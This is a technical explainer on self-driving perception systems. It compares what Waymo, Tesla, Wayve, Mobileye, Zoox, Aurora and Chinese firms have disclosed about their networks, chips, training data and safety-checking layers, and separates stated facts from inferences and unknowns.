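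The part of the chip that runs neural networks is called the carTPU. It runs camera and radar backbones, which turn each sensor's data into features, with as much as possible running in parallel. It then runs a fusion network that merges the features, the step where delay matters most. No separate lidar backbone is listed among the carTPU's tasks. The chip's two graphics processors (GPUs) handle point clouds and the calculations that convert radar waves into distance, speed and angle. Some lidar and radar data bypass the chip and go straight to the main computer.

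| Property | Published figure |
|---|---|
| carTPU throughput, 8-bit integers | 160 trillion operations a second (160 TOPS) |
| carTPU throughput, 16-bit numbers | 80 trillion operations a second |
| carTPU on-chip memory | 64 MB |
| carTPU bandwidth to external memory | 160 GB a second |
| Power limit of the whole chip | Under 75 watts |

Waymo designed the chip to shorten the time between receiving the first pixel and outputting the embedding. A data-centre processor often collects many inputs and processes them as one batch, which raises throughput but delays the first input. That delay is too long for a car, so the camera hardware starts processing an image before it is complete, staying only a few hundred lines of pixels behind the sensor. The carTPU runs long instructions in a fixed order without branches, which makes its timing predictable.

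Some choices add delay, such as having the chip combine several frames to remove noise and improve night vision. Waymo charted its speed improvements only relative to its starting point, so the delay in milliseconds is unknown.

The chip can crop windows of any size from the camera images, so that a network processes only the parts it needs. This saves a lot of computation when there are 13 cameras. The system has to choose the windows, and Waymo hasn't disclosed how it does so. The choice matters because a distant pedestrian who appears only in a shrunken copy of the image might cover too few pixels to detect, even if the camera recorded her clearly.

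### How large could the networks be?

The hardware sets upper limits on network size, but those limits depend heavily on how Waymo uses the hardware. Suppose the fusion network has a hundredth of a second to run and stores each weight in one byte. The carTPU can read 1.6 GB from external memory in that time, enough for 1.6 billion weights if it reads each one once.

Arithmetic probably sets a much lower limit. In a hundredth of a second, the carTPU can do at most 1.6 trillion operations. A network that processes images applies the same weight at many positions, and each use takes a multiplication and an addition. With 10,000 positions, one weight needs 20,000 operations, so the limit is

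1.6 × 10¹² / (2 × 10⁴) = 80 million weights

The time and the number of positions in this example are assumptions, so the result is only an illustration, not an estimate of Waymo's network. Doubling the time doubles the limit, and doubling the positions halves it. Sparse networks, which skip empty space, could have more weights. The limit is lower in practice because a real chip never sustains its peak rate throughout a calculation, and the fusion network has to share the chip with the camera and radar backbones. The 64 MB of on-chip memory doesn't cap the network's size, because the software can split a larger network into pieces and load them in turn.

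The published throughput is also unclear. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,000 TOPS for "these ASICs" (custom chips), but not the number of chips or the precision of the arithmetic. TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis* treats the figure as the total for all the chips. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, each driving module has two. At 160 TOPS each, they would reach 320, less than a third of Waymo's figure. Lower-precision arithmetic or the other processors on the chips might explain the difference, or the live report from Hot Chips may contain a mistake. Anyone who takes 1,000 TOPS as the 8-bit capacity could overestimate the size of network the chips can run by a factor of three.

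None of this gives the size of the VLM. Waymo describes the custom chip as processing data before it reaches the "core ML brain", and ServeTheHome's report places the VLM among the tasks that can tolerate more delay. Waymo names AMD and NVIDIA among its partners but doesn't say which processor runs which network. It says the computer works like two engines that normally share the load, and that if one fails the other takes over. Waymo hasn't described how the networks would change after such a failure. The car might switch to smaller networks or run the same ones less often, and either could affect what it detects on the way to a safe stop.

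The evidence about the kinds of network is firmer. Waymo built the chip in its sixth-generation cars for models "from sparse convolutions to dense transformers". Sparse convolutions suit lidar scans, which are mostly empty, so it is a reasonable guess that part of the encoder in those cars uses them.

### MoST and learned object vectors

Waymo's engineers publish many research papers that explain methods in far more detail than the company's posts do. The paper closest to the encoder is *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Its network represents each part of a scene as a vector, a learned list of numbers, and uses the vectors to forecast where road users will go.

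The network starts with a lidar point cloud and divides it into points inside the boxes of detected road users, points on the ground, and the remaining points. The ground is split into tiles 10 metres square. The network's preparation software clusters the remaining points into objects, which may include a fallen branch or a pedestrian the detector rejected for low confidence. For each object or tile, the network finds the matching image features using an image model already trained on a very large collection of pictures. It then adds information about shape and position, combines 11 frames from one second, and outputs one vector. A whole scene takes a few hundred vectors.

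The forecasting network receives the vectors together with the usual boxes, lanes and traffic lights. Mu and colleagues compared MoST with Wayformer, a forecaster that does not receive the vectors. For each road user, both predict six possible paths over the next eight seconds. The average error of the best path was 58 centimetres with Wayformer and 52 with MoST, and a score that also takes confidence into account rose from 41.1 to 43.8. Different versions of MoST produced these two improved results, and neither version achieved both.

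The vectors also made up for missing boxes. When Mu and colleagues removed half of the road users' boxes at random, the score was 41.6, still slightly above Wayformer's score with all of them. Removing half of the map segments did more harm, lowering the score to 35.0. The boxes were removed at random, but real detectors tend to miss people who are far away or half hidden, and those people also return few lidar points for the clustering program to find.

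*Understanding AI* suggests that a vector might capture the position of a pedestrian's head and limbs. This is plausible, but the experiments give it limited support, since adding image features only to the road users helped least. Mu and colleagues suggest this is because a box is usually enough to describe how a road user moves, and because a scene contains few road users compared with everything else.

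Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, inferred the link between MoST and Waymo's taxis from a Waymo diagram that labels the encoder's output as objects and sensor embeddings. He wrote "I suspect" that this refers to a system like MoST, and reported that Waymo had told him little about how it represents objects. The inference is reasonable, since both designs pass on readable objects together with learned vectors. But MoST receives its boxes from a separate perception system, whereas the encoder has to produce objects itself, so MoST can't be the whole encoder, even if Waymo adopted its vectors.

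Other Waymo research is less directly about the car's perception. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke's slides from a Waymo talk, presents a way to adjust a traffic model after its main training so that simulated drivers stop getting too close to pedestrians. This method is *shown in research*, so it may reach the cars years later, in another form, or not at all.

### Checking a path while the car drives

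Waymo keeps readable objects mainly so that software can check a path against them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar, but he gave no figures (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, because strict safety standards favour a company with years of testing.

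The argument itself is sound as far as it goes. A program can't apply a traffic rule to a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, but it can apply one to a box. Waymo hasn't published its rules, but a simple one might reject a path if the car couldn't stop in time:

*d* < *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest object on the path, *v* is the car's speed and *a* is the strongest braking possible on the road. At 17 mph and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.6 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. The check would catch a planner that had failed to account for a pedestrian's box. But if the encoder never produced the box, *d* would be the distance to the next object beyond her, and the path would pass the check.

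The layer therefore adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the networks it checks. If one proposed path in a million is dangerous and the layer catches 99 per cent of those, one path in 100 million gets through. But if half of the dangerous paths result from missed objects and the layer relies on the same object list, it catches none of that half. About one path in 2 million then gets through, fifty times as many.

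Waymo says the world decoder produces signals for validating paths, so at least some of the validation layer's input appears to come from the model it checks. The layer might also read lidar data directly, which would make it more independent, but Waymo hasn't said so. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is more than a list of fixed rules. If a learned network has to predict whether another car will give way, even a strict limit on collisions depends on that prediction.

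Someone with access to the software could test this fairly directly by taking recordings in which people had labelled every road user, deleting a pedestrian from the encoder's object list and leaving the sensor data unchanged. If the layer still rejected a path through the pedestrian, it would have some source of information other than that list. They could also feed it paths known to be dangerous or safe, and measure how many dangerous ones it stops and how often it rejects safe ones. Unnecessary hard braking has its own risks, especially with a car close behind. To estimate the benefit on real roads, they would also need to know how often the layer intervenes and how many of the dangerous paths resulted from a missed object. Waymo may well have run these tests, but it hasn't published results.

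The table sets out the main points for the cars now on the road.

| Question | Stated for the deployed system | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sizes | Small students mirror the structure of larger teachers | The carTPU limits how large and fast the sensor networks can be | The number of weights in any network, and which processor runs the VLM |
| Training data | Human driving, the cars' own driving and simulation | Probably at least as much as the 203,000 hours used for EMMA | The total, the mix, and the number of examples of each kind of object |
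| Form of the objects | Readable objects together with embeddings | Learned vectors like MoST's, as Understanding AI suspects | The list of classes, and what the embeddings contain |
| Detection errors by class and distance | No rates | Waymo almost certainly measures them, since it has labelled recordings | How often the cars miss a child at 20 metres, or a cyclist at 60 |
| Disagreements between VLM and encoder | Both feed the world decoder, and the VLM gives hints | Training sets how much each one counts | Which prevails in a given scene, and how long an old hint stays in use |
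| Rules of the checking layer | It checks every path against physical limits and traffic law | It depends at least partly on the main model's outputs | The rules and margins, any sensor input of its own, how often it intervenes, and what the car does after a rejection |

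## What has Tesla disclosed about its networks?

Tesla now says that one large network in the car turns camera video into steering and acceleration. In 2021 the company named the parts of its perception system and explained what each one did, but its recent talks mostly cover the network's inputs, outputs and training. Most of the public detail comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team in 2021, and Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads its AI work. Tesla calls the system Full Self-Driving (FSD). In customers' cars it is driver assistance, but Tesla also uses it to run robotaxis with nobody supervising from inside the car.

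### AI Day 2021: one backbone, many heads

At its public AI Day presentation in August 2021, Tesla (2021) showed how its perception network had developed over four years. Each camera supplied images of 1,280 by 960 pixels about 36 times a second. A convolutional backbone called a RegNet turned each image into feature maps at several scales, and another block passed information between the scales. Karpathy gave the example of a small patch that might be a car. The coarser maps show that it lies where the highway meets the horizon, which makes a car more likely.

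Several heads then used the same features to find cars, traffic lights, lanes and other things. Tesla called this design a HydraNet. Sharing one backbone saved computation, and engineers could change one head without retesting the others. They often stored the backbone's features on disk and trained only the heads, and occasionally retrained the whole network.

The heads located things in the image, but a car needs to know where they are on the ground. Tesla first converted image positions into ground positions with hand-written code. This approach failed when engineers worked on Smart Summon, which drives the car through a car park to its owner. Kerbs that looked accurate in the images came out badly distorted on the ground, because the conversion needed a very precise depth for every pixel. A single vehicle could also span five of the eight cameras, so no one camera captured all of it.

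Tesla therefore had a transformer produce the bird's-eye view directly, the year before BEVFormer appeared. Each cell of the top-down grid has a query **q**, computed from its position. Each piece of each image has a key **k**, which describes its content and rough location, and a value **v**, which holds its features. The network fills the cell with a weighted mixture of the values:

cell = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ **v**ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is large if **q** · **k**ⱼ is large

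If a lorry hides the spot where a kerb should appear, the cell can use information from other parts of the images. A fixed geometric projection would instead use the pixels showing the side of the lorry. Because camera angles vary slightly from car to car, the software first warps each image to match a standard virtual camera.

The network also stored past features in two queues. It added to the first about every 27 milliseconds, so a car that had just been hidden by passing traffic was still in memory. It added to the second each time the Tesla had travelled a fixed distance, so a long wait at a red light did not push out the lane arrows it had driven over on the way there.

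In another talk that year, Karpathy described the training set for the first version of the software to work without radar. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, it had a million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours, with six billion labelled objects. Tesla employed 1,000 people to label images, according to Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving*. They labelled a 3D reconstruction of the scene, so they didn't have to label each camera's images separately.

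### Occupancy and lanes, 2022 and 2023

A HydraNet head can miss an object that isn't in its training data. Stephen (2022), in *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained*, gives the example of an overturned truck. Stephen also notes that near the horizon, about two pixels determine the depth of a large area, so a map of drivable ground is unreliable there.

In 2022, Tesla described an occupancy network for detecting general obstacles. Tesmanian's *Tesla found a solution to general obstacle detection* quotes Elluswamy as saying that every point in space has "a probability of being occupied and also its future motion". The motion gives the speed of whatever fills a voxel, which occupancy alone does not. Teslarati, a Tesla news site, also quoted him as saying that software can render images from the predicted volume. In principle, the network can be trained without hand-drawn labels by comparing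 these images with real camera images.

Elluswamy (2023) explained the design in *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, a talk at a computer-vision conference. Video from eight cameras goes through a backbone and then a transformer, which applies attention across space and time. Further layers expand the result into voxels. When asked about voxel size, he gave no figure and called it a trade-off between memory and computing. He also described a limit of occupancy, which is that smoke and flying paper fill space but a car can drive through them.

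For lanes, Tesla used a network that works like a language model. It describes the lanes as a sequence of tokens, including the points where they fork or merge, and predicts each token *t* from the video and the tokens before it:

P(lanes | video) = ∏ₖ P(*t*ₖ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁, video)

Elluswamy used an example to explain why the network predicts lanes token by token. In his example, there is a 60 per cent chance of one lane and a 40 per cent chance of two. A network that predicts everything at once may average these to about 1.4 lanes, which a planner cannot use. Predicting token by token makes the network output either one lane or two.

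Tesla increasingly used software to produce the labels. It combined video from several cars that had driven through the same place, reconstructed the place in 3D, and ran larger networks on the reconstruction to mark lanes and traffic lights. The cars themselves used only ordinary navigation maps, and Elluswamy said an error of 20 or even 50 metres in these was acceptable.

In 2022 Tesla's system still had recognisable modules. 42HOW, a car-technology site, described a diagram from that year's AI Day in which occupancy, lanes and objects feed into path planning. Touretzky (2022) recorded in *notes from Tesla's AI Day* that the networks in the car had a billion weights in total.

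### Version 12 replaces the driving code

In version 12, which reached customers in 2024, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network. It has never explained in detail what happened to the older perception networks. It may have used them as the starting point for the new network, kept them to produce extra outputs, or retired them.

An audience member at the 2023 talk asked how the separate modules would fit into version 12. Elluswamy answered that occupancy already helped the car avoid collisions, for example with the moving arms of construction vehicles, and that Tesla made sure the planning system respected it. So occupancy restricted the car's path in 2023 (*stated for the deployed system*). Whether it still did in version 12 is *unknown*.

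### The October 2025 account

Tesla's fullest description of the end-to-end network is a talk for the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, said that the network no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries in order to drive. It takes in camera video, the car's speed and other motion data, and the route, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. In a post on X the same week, reproduced in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), he also listed maps and sound as inputs.

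To illustrate the scale of the problem, the post divides 30 seconds of video into patches of 5 by 5 pixels:

7 cameras × 36 frames a second × 30 seconds × 5 million pixels / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion patches

The post gives a total of about 2 billion inputs, although 30 seconds of sound and motion data would add fewer than 2 million. In 2026 Elluswamy called the sum an illustration and "not the exact configuration", so it isn't evidence that FSD keeps 30 seconds of full-resolution video in memory.

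He gave several reasons for training end to end. Human preferences are hard to write as code. If a large puddle covers the lane, the car has to weigh driving through it against briefly using the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on how far ahead the road is clear. Intentions are hard to define too. One of his videos shows a car waiting for chickens to cross the road, and another shows a car backing up and driving around geese that are standing still. He also said that the interface between perception and planning loses information, especially about uncertainty. In the post, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that with end-to-end training, gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Finally, one network takes a predictable time to run, while ordinary code with many branches may not.

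These are good arguments against hand-written planners and separately trained modules. They are weaker against Waymo's design, where driving errors also adjust the perception network and the sensor chip runs in predictable time.

Elluswamy said that Tesla's cars together drive the equivalent of 500 years every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, more than 20 times the largest amount Waymo's researchers used to train EMMA. Tesla can't store it all, and most of it is uneventful. To pick out useful clips, its "data engine" can use preset triggers or small networks to detect particular situations, and it can compare what the driving network predicted with what happened. Tesla hasn't published how many hours it keeps.

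As evidence that this works, he showed a video of a car ahead of a Tesla losing control on a wet highway. FSD was braking at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back towards the Tesla's lane. The example is impressive, but one video can't show how often FSD brakes hard for a car that then recovers.

Elluswamy called evaluation the most difficult problem and warned that good open-loop results may not carry over to real driving, as researchers have also found. Tesla therefore trained a neural simulator. The driving network computes an action *a* from the situation *s*, and the simulator computes the next situation from both:

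*a*ₜ = driver(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = simulator(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Tesla can test its driving software in a closed loop by running it in turn with the simulator. The simulator generates video for all eight cameras at once, and one demonstration lasted six minutes. It can learn from bad driving as well as good, since it only needs to predict what follows an action. Tesla can also replay an old failure with new software. In one example, the old version drove rather close to a pedestrian who came out from behind a car, and the new version moved aside earlier. Engineers can also alter a recording so that another car cuts in.

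In 2026 Elluswamy said that the simulator and the driving network can use the same training data. If they do, they may share the same gaps, as Waymo's Driver and Critic might. Tesla has shown realistic simulated video but hasn't published a measurement of how well simulated results match real ones.

### Two chips and version 15

Elluswamy (2026) gave another talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, at a conference workshop in June 2026. He repeated much of the 2025 account and said 1.3 million vehicles had the software. He also said each car's computer has two of Tesla's AI4 chips, with separate power supplies and sensor connections. Both chips run a copy of the networks, the copies check each other, and either chip can drive the car if the other fails.

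This protects well against a broken chip but much less against perception errors, because two copies with the same weights and the same images will usually miss the same pedestrian. Elluswamy added that Tesla uses both chips together for "higher levels of intelligence" when both work, so the car presumably loses some ability when one fails, though he didn't say how much.

Tesla began sending FSD version 15 to a first group of customers on November 21, 2026, and planned a wider release for December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. The latest version, 15.0.3, has the same release notes as 15.0.2, Reed (2026) reported on December 7 in *Tesla FSD 15.0.3 Release Notes*. Cars with Tesla's previous computer, Hardware 3, aren't expected to get version 15, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载*.

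The release notes describe a new vision encoder, the part that turns images into features. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis and its humanoid robot, Optimus. Internet videos may show objects that rarely appear in driving footage. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* lists potholes, small animals, road signs and debris among the things Tesla says the car now detects better.

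Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, in which a driver has to take over for safety. Nedelea points out that Tesla gives no starting figure. Faisal cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that version 15 would drive about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the whole system, not perception alone.

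### Do the readable outputs affect the driving?

In response to the worry that nobody can inspect an end-to-end network, Elluswamy says the same model can produce other outputs on request, including occupancy, objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in plain language. It can also build a 3D model of the street from soft coloured shapes called Gaussians in about 220 milliseconds. If a car parks too close to another, for example, engineers can check whether the model got the other car's shape wrong.

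Such outputs can affect driving during training. If the network learns several tasks together, its loss might be

*L* = *L*(driving) + Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ *L*ᵢ

where *L*ᵢ is the error in task *i*, such as occupancy, and *λ*ᵢ is its importance. The occupancy errors then change weights that the driving output also uses. Elluswamy said these tasks can be "quite helpful" for predicting the right action, but he published no comparison with a network trained without them. In UniAD's experiments, extra heads on a shared backbone made planning slightly worse unless the planner could use their results.

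Tesla could remove the occupancy output after training without changing how the car drives, unless a later step reads that output. Elluswamy said in 2025 that only the control actions matter in the car and called everything else "auxiliary". In 2026 he described the outputs as "reasoning traces that help produce the correct action". Both descriptions could be true if the traces help only in training or only in some situations, but they don't establish whether the car uses the traces on an ordinary drive.

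Some evidence suggests that customers' cars produce readable outputs. According to the 2025 post, a small version of the language-reasoning model was already running in version 14. Elluswamy said the model can reason for longer when a situation requires it and otherwise produce the controls directly, because constant reasoning would take too long. He didn't say how the car decides when to reason, or how often it does.

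Version 15 also has Reality View, a live picture of the street from a virtual camera above the car. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that AI generates the video using half of one neural-network accelerator on the chip, according to the Chinese car-news agency 网通社 (*特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力*, 2026). The picture includes the planned path, but it is a separate output of the software. As with UniAD's boxes, a pedestrian missing from it may therefore still be in the features used to steer the car.

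Whether these outputs affect the car's path matters because Elluswamy says they help to guarantee safety. If the model correctly outputs that cones block the road, this shows that it can recognise the blockage, but not that the car will stop. Manalu and colleagues found that the written reasons produced by other driving models often had little influence on the path. Tesla could test this the same way, by changing the text or the predicted occupancy and checking whether the steering changes.

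### What outsiders can add

Rough specifications for AI4 come from earlier outside analysis, reported by 网通社. Compared with Hardware 3, AI4 has 20 processor cores instead of 12 and three neural-network accelerators instead of two, and the accelerators' top speed is 2.2 GHz instead of 2. Its total capacity is an estimated 300 to 500 trillion operations a second. The report says the chip is about five times as fast as its predecessor, but the extra accelerator and higher clock speed would make it only 1.65 times as fast (1.5 × 1.1). If both figures are right, each accelerator must do about three times as much work per cycle as before.

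网通社 also quotes Elluswamy as saying that version 15 has about 10 billion weights, up from about 1 billion. If the network runs 36 times a second and each use of a weight takes two operations, the hardware estimate implies that the chips can use every weight at most roughly 400 to 700 times per run. One frame from each of seven cameras together contains 1.4 million of the 5-by-5-pixel patches in Elluswamy's illustration, so the network can't apply most of its weights to every patch. It must condense the images early, leave many weights idle or run some parts less often.

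Much less is public about the current software. In Understanding AI, Lee wonders whether Tesla plays down how modular its software is for marketing purposes, since investors like the idea of a radically different approach. He reasons that any developer has to deal with large models being slow, error-prone and hard to debug, and he thinks Waymo's system without its sensor fusion encoder would look very similar to Tesla's. His guess is plausible, but it rests on the companies' own diagrams and statements.

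People who test-drive the cars can observe how the software behaves but not how it is designed. Nedelea describes a drive of about 25 minutes in which Sawyer Merritt, who covers Tesla online, found version 15 more cautious around pedestrians than version 14. The car braked for someone running across a car park before Merritt noticed him.

Tesla has published few research papers on driving and hasn't entered its networks in public benchmarks such as nuScenes. Its release notes don't always change with the software. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) read October's identical notes as a sign of bug fixes, but readers can't tell which bugs, or whether any affected perception. Tesla publishes collision figures, which measure the car and its supervising driver together, but no perception error rates. Regulators may have more information, including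 NHTSA, whose public copies of Tesla's crash reports have contained redactions, and the Dutch authority that approved FSD.

The rows below are the same as for Waymo.

| Question | Stated for the deployed system | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sizes | About 10 billion weights in version 15 | Most weights can't apply to every patch of every image | The size of each part, and how many weights are active at a time |
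| Training data | Selected video from customers' cars, plus millions of internet videos for the vision encoder | The selection contains far more rare events than ordinary driving does | The total hours, the mix, and the number of examples of each kind of object |
| Form of the objects | Learned features drive the car, and the model can also output objects and occupancy | Some modules may remain, as Understanding AI suspects | Which readable outputs run in customers' cars, and whether they influence driving |
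| Detection errors by class and distance | No rates | Tesla almost certainly measures them, since it labels recorded scenes automatically | How often the cars miss a child at 20 metres, or a cyclist at 60 |
| Disagreements between VLM and encoder | One model can reason in words or output controls directly, and a small reasoning model ran in version 14 | The words and the path could conflict, as in other driving models | When the car reasons, and which prevails in a conflict |
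| Rules of the checking layer | Two copies of the networks check each other | The copies share most perception errors | Whether occupancy or any fixed rule can still block a path |

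## How much do other developers disclose, and which systems can anyone inspect?

Waymo, Tesla and most of their competitors describe their designs but don't let outsiders run their networks. A few projects publish networks that anyone can download and test, but as far as outsiders know, no large driverless fleet uses any of them.

### Wayve: one network for many cars

Wayve, a London company, trains a single network to drive cars that other companies build. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees that at a very simple level sensor data go into one huge neural network and motion comes out. Wayve trains the network on many combinations of cameras, radar and lidar so each carmaker can choose its own sensors. The car Kendall showed his interviewers had only cameras, while Driving Vision News (2026)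 took a test ride in a Ford that also had radar. A good result for one Wayve car therefore may not apply to another.

Wayve's training data fill tens of petabytes, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Much of this comes from Wayve's own drivers, and some also comes from delivery vans run by partners such as Asda and Ocado. Software groups the recordings, without using human labels, to find unusual events, and Wayve concentrates training on situations that the network handles badly. The hours of driving can't be calculated from the size of the data without the recording rate. Ten petabytes would hold about 280,000 hours at 10 megabytes a second but only 28,000 at 100.

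Kendall doesn't think more data alone will eliminate the network's errors, and says the architecture itself has to be safe by design. How Wayve does this is unclear. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram but could find no explanation of it. A 2024 Wayve post mentions an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which Wayve trains partly in simulation and which can use data from extra sensors. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that the system produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. These could be three names for one component or three separate components. Kendall says that mixing fixed rules with learned driving often gives "the worst of both worlds", so the safety subsystem is probably learned (*inferred*). Whether it can overrule the main network is *unknown*.

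Wayve's engineers argue that hand-written safety logic fails in situations its programmers didn't foresee. Claims Journal notes that Waymo still considers rules necessary for safety. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions. Nissan's engineers are assessing the system closely, so the difficulty doesn't come only from what Wayve tells the public. Kendall replies that tools for understanding such networks have improved, and that it's naive to expect to trace an intelligent machine's behaviour to a single line of code. He may be right, but a crash investigator could work with less detail than that, such as whether the network had registered the pedestrian.

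Since September 3, 2026, Uber passengers in London have been able to ride in Wayve's cars with a human supervising (Wayve, 2026). A screen shows them the planned path. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a standard way to test the datasets behind self-driving systems, which Wayve worked on with researchers. Outsiders would learn more from a published result for Wayve's own data than from the size of that data.

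### Mobileye: two separate views of the road

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving chips and software, has its chips in more than 230 million vehicles, mostly for ordinary driver assistance. For driverless cars, it builds two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each has to detect everything that matters for driving. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone.

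When BEVFusion lost its lidar, it could no longer use its camera features, even though they were intact. Two separate channels can't fail this way, but they have the usual weakness of late fusion, because each channel may discard weak evidence before the system combines it.

Mobileye's main argument is about testing. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in

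10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸ hours

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below *p* per hour, a tester needs about 3/*p* hours without a failure. Testing each channel separately therefore takes about 30,000 hours per channel, while testing a fused system as a whole to the same overall rate takes about 300 million. These results are consistent with Mobileye's figures of "tens of thousands" and "hundreds of millions" of hours.

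The weak point is the assumption that the two channels fail independently. For multiplying their failure rates to be valid, the radar-lidar channel must fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 of the hours in which the camera channel fails. To show this directly, testers would need about 30,000 camera failures without a matching failure in the other channel, which would take 300 million hours at one camera failure per 10,000 hours. Three million hours could show a limit of 1 in 100, but the combined failure rate could then be 100 times as high as Mobileye's argument assumes. Simulation and staged tests can help, though they may miss unexpected causes of failure that the channels share. Heavy snow could cause both to fail. In the simulated snow that Zhang and colleagues tested, a camera detector and a lidar detector both scored close to zero.

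The two channels will sometimes disagree, and a car that braked whenever either one detected something would brake for the false alarms of both. Mobileye's annual report for 2025 describes a method called Primary/Guardian/Fallback. As the names suggest, the primary system's answer stands unless the guardian rejects it, in which case the fallback takes over. Mobileye says the whole system fails only if two subsystems fail at once. It contrasts this with competitors' "monolithic" systems, which it says can learn misleading shortcuts and leave engineers fixing rare cases one by one. The report contains no measurements to support the comparison, and Mobileye's own software also includes end-to-end networks.

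The amount of redundancy depends on the product. The Volkswagen ID. Buzz robotaxi has 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. SuperVision, Mobileye's most advanced driver-assistance system on the market, has 11 cameras, and radar is optional. A SuperVision car may therefore have only the camera channel, with the driver as the backup.

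### Zoox and Aurora: checks on the main system

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, runs robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) lists their sensors as cameras, lidar and radar, and the software merges the sensor data into one model of the surroundings. Zoox divides the driving software into the classical stages, from localization to control. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), written by Zoox and published by CleanTechnica, adds that a separate collision checker uses "its own perception and algorithms" to determine whether each planned path is safe.

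Waymo hasn't said whether its own checking layer is as independent as Zoox's. If Zoox's main system missed a pedestrian, the checker could still find her in the sensor data and intervene. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the checker looks for obstacles along the intended path in raw sensor readings, partly with geometric calculations that engineers can follow and partly with deep learning. A geometric method can detect something solid ahead without identifying it. But the checker appears to depend on the same sensors as the main system, so neither would detect a pedestrian whom no sensor had registered.

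Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Zoox's main measure is the estimated number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, which it compares with figures for human drivers on similar roads. Zoox combines simulation, replays of recorded drives and tests on closed courses. It uses the closed courses partly to test perception, because it finds some difficult scenes hard to simulate accurately. The robotaxi must also do at least as well as ordinary human drivers in simulations of rare emergencies.

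The framework explains how Zoox calculates its estimates but doesn't give the results. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the framework reflects the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That may be enough driving to check the predicted rate of minor collisions, but it is far too little to check the predicted rate of deaths, since American drivers average roughly 80 million miles per death.

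Aurora, which began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, uses cameras, radar and its own long-range lidar. Most lidars send out pulses, but Aurora's long-range unit sends a continuous beam and measures the change in its frequency as well as the delay. An object approaching at speed *v* shifts the frequency by

Δ*f* = 2*v* / *λ*

where *λ* is the wavelength. At 1,550 nanometres, a typical value for such lidars, a walking speed of 1.5 metres a second gives a shift of about 1.9 million cycles a second. The truck can therefore measure speed from a single scan, without tracking the object first. It measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, so a pedestrian crossing straight in front of the truck still requires several scans.

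Aurora has described two perception systems. The main one detects ordinary road users, and the second, the "Remainder Explainer", accounts for sensor readings the first leaves unexplained, such as those from a mattress. Learned models propose and rank driving paths within fixed rules that Aurora calls invariants. The company has published the structure of its safety case, including the claims it must support, but not most of the evidence for those claims.

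### Baidu, Pony.ai and XPeng

The Chinese companies disclose many specifications but less about how their software works. Pony.ai lists 34 sensors on its seventh-generation robotaxi, introduced in 2025, including nine lidars, 14 cameras and four radars. It trains the driving software partly in a simulator called PonyWorld. Baidu says a large model called ADFM, which combines perception and planning, drives its Apollo Go taxis. It also lists ten layers of redundancy and six strategies for stopping a car safely. Backups like these help when a sensor or computer fails, but the lists don't explain how the car would notice that a working network had failed to detect a person.

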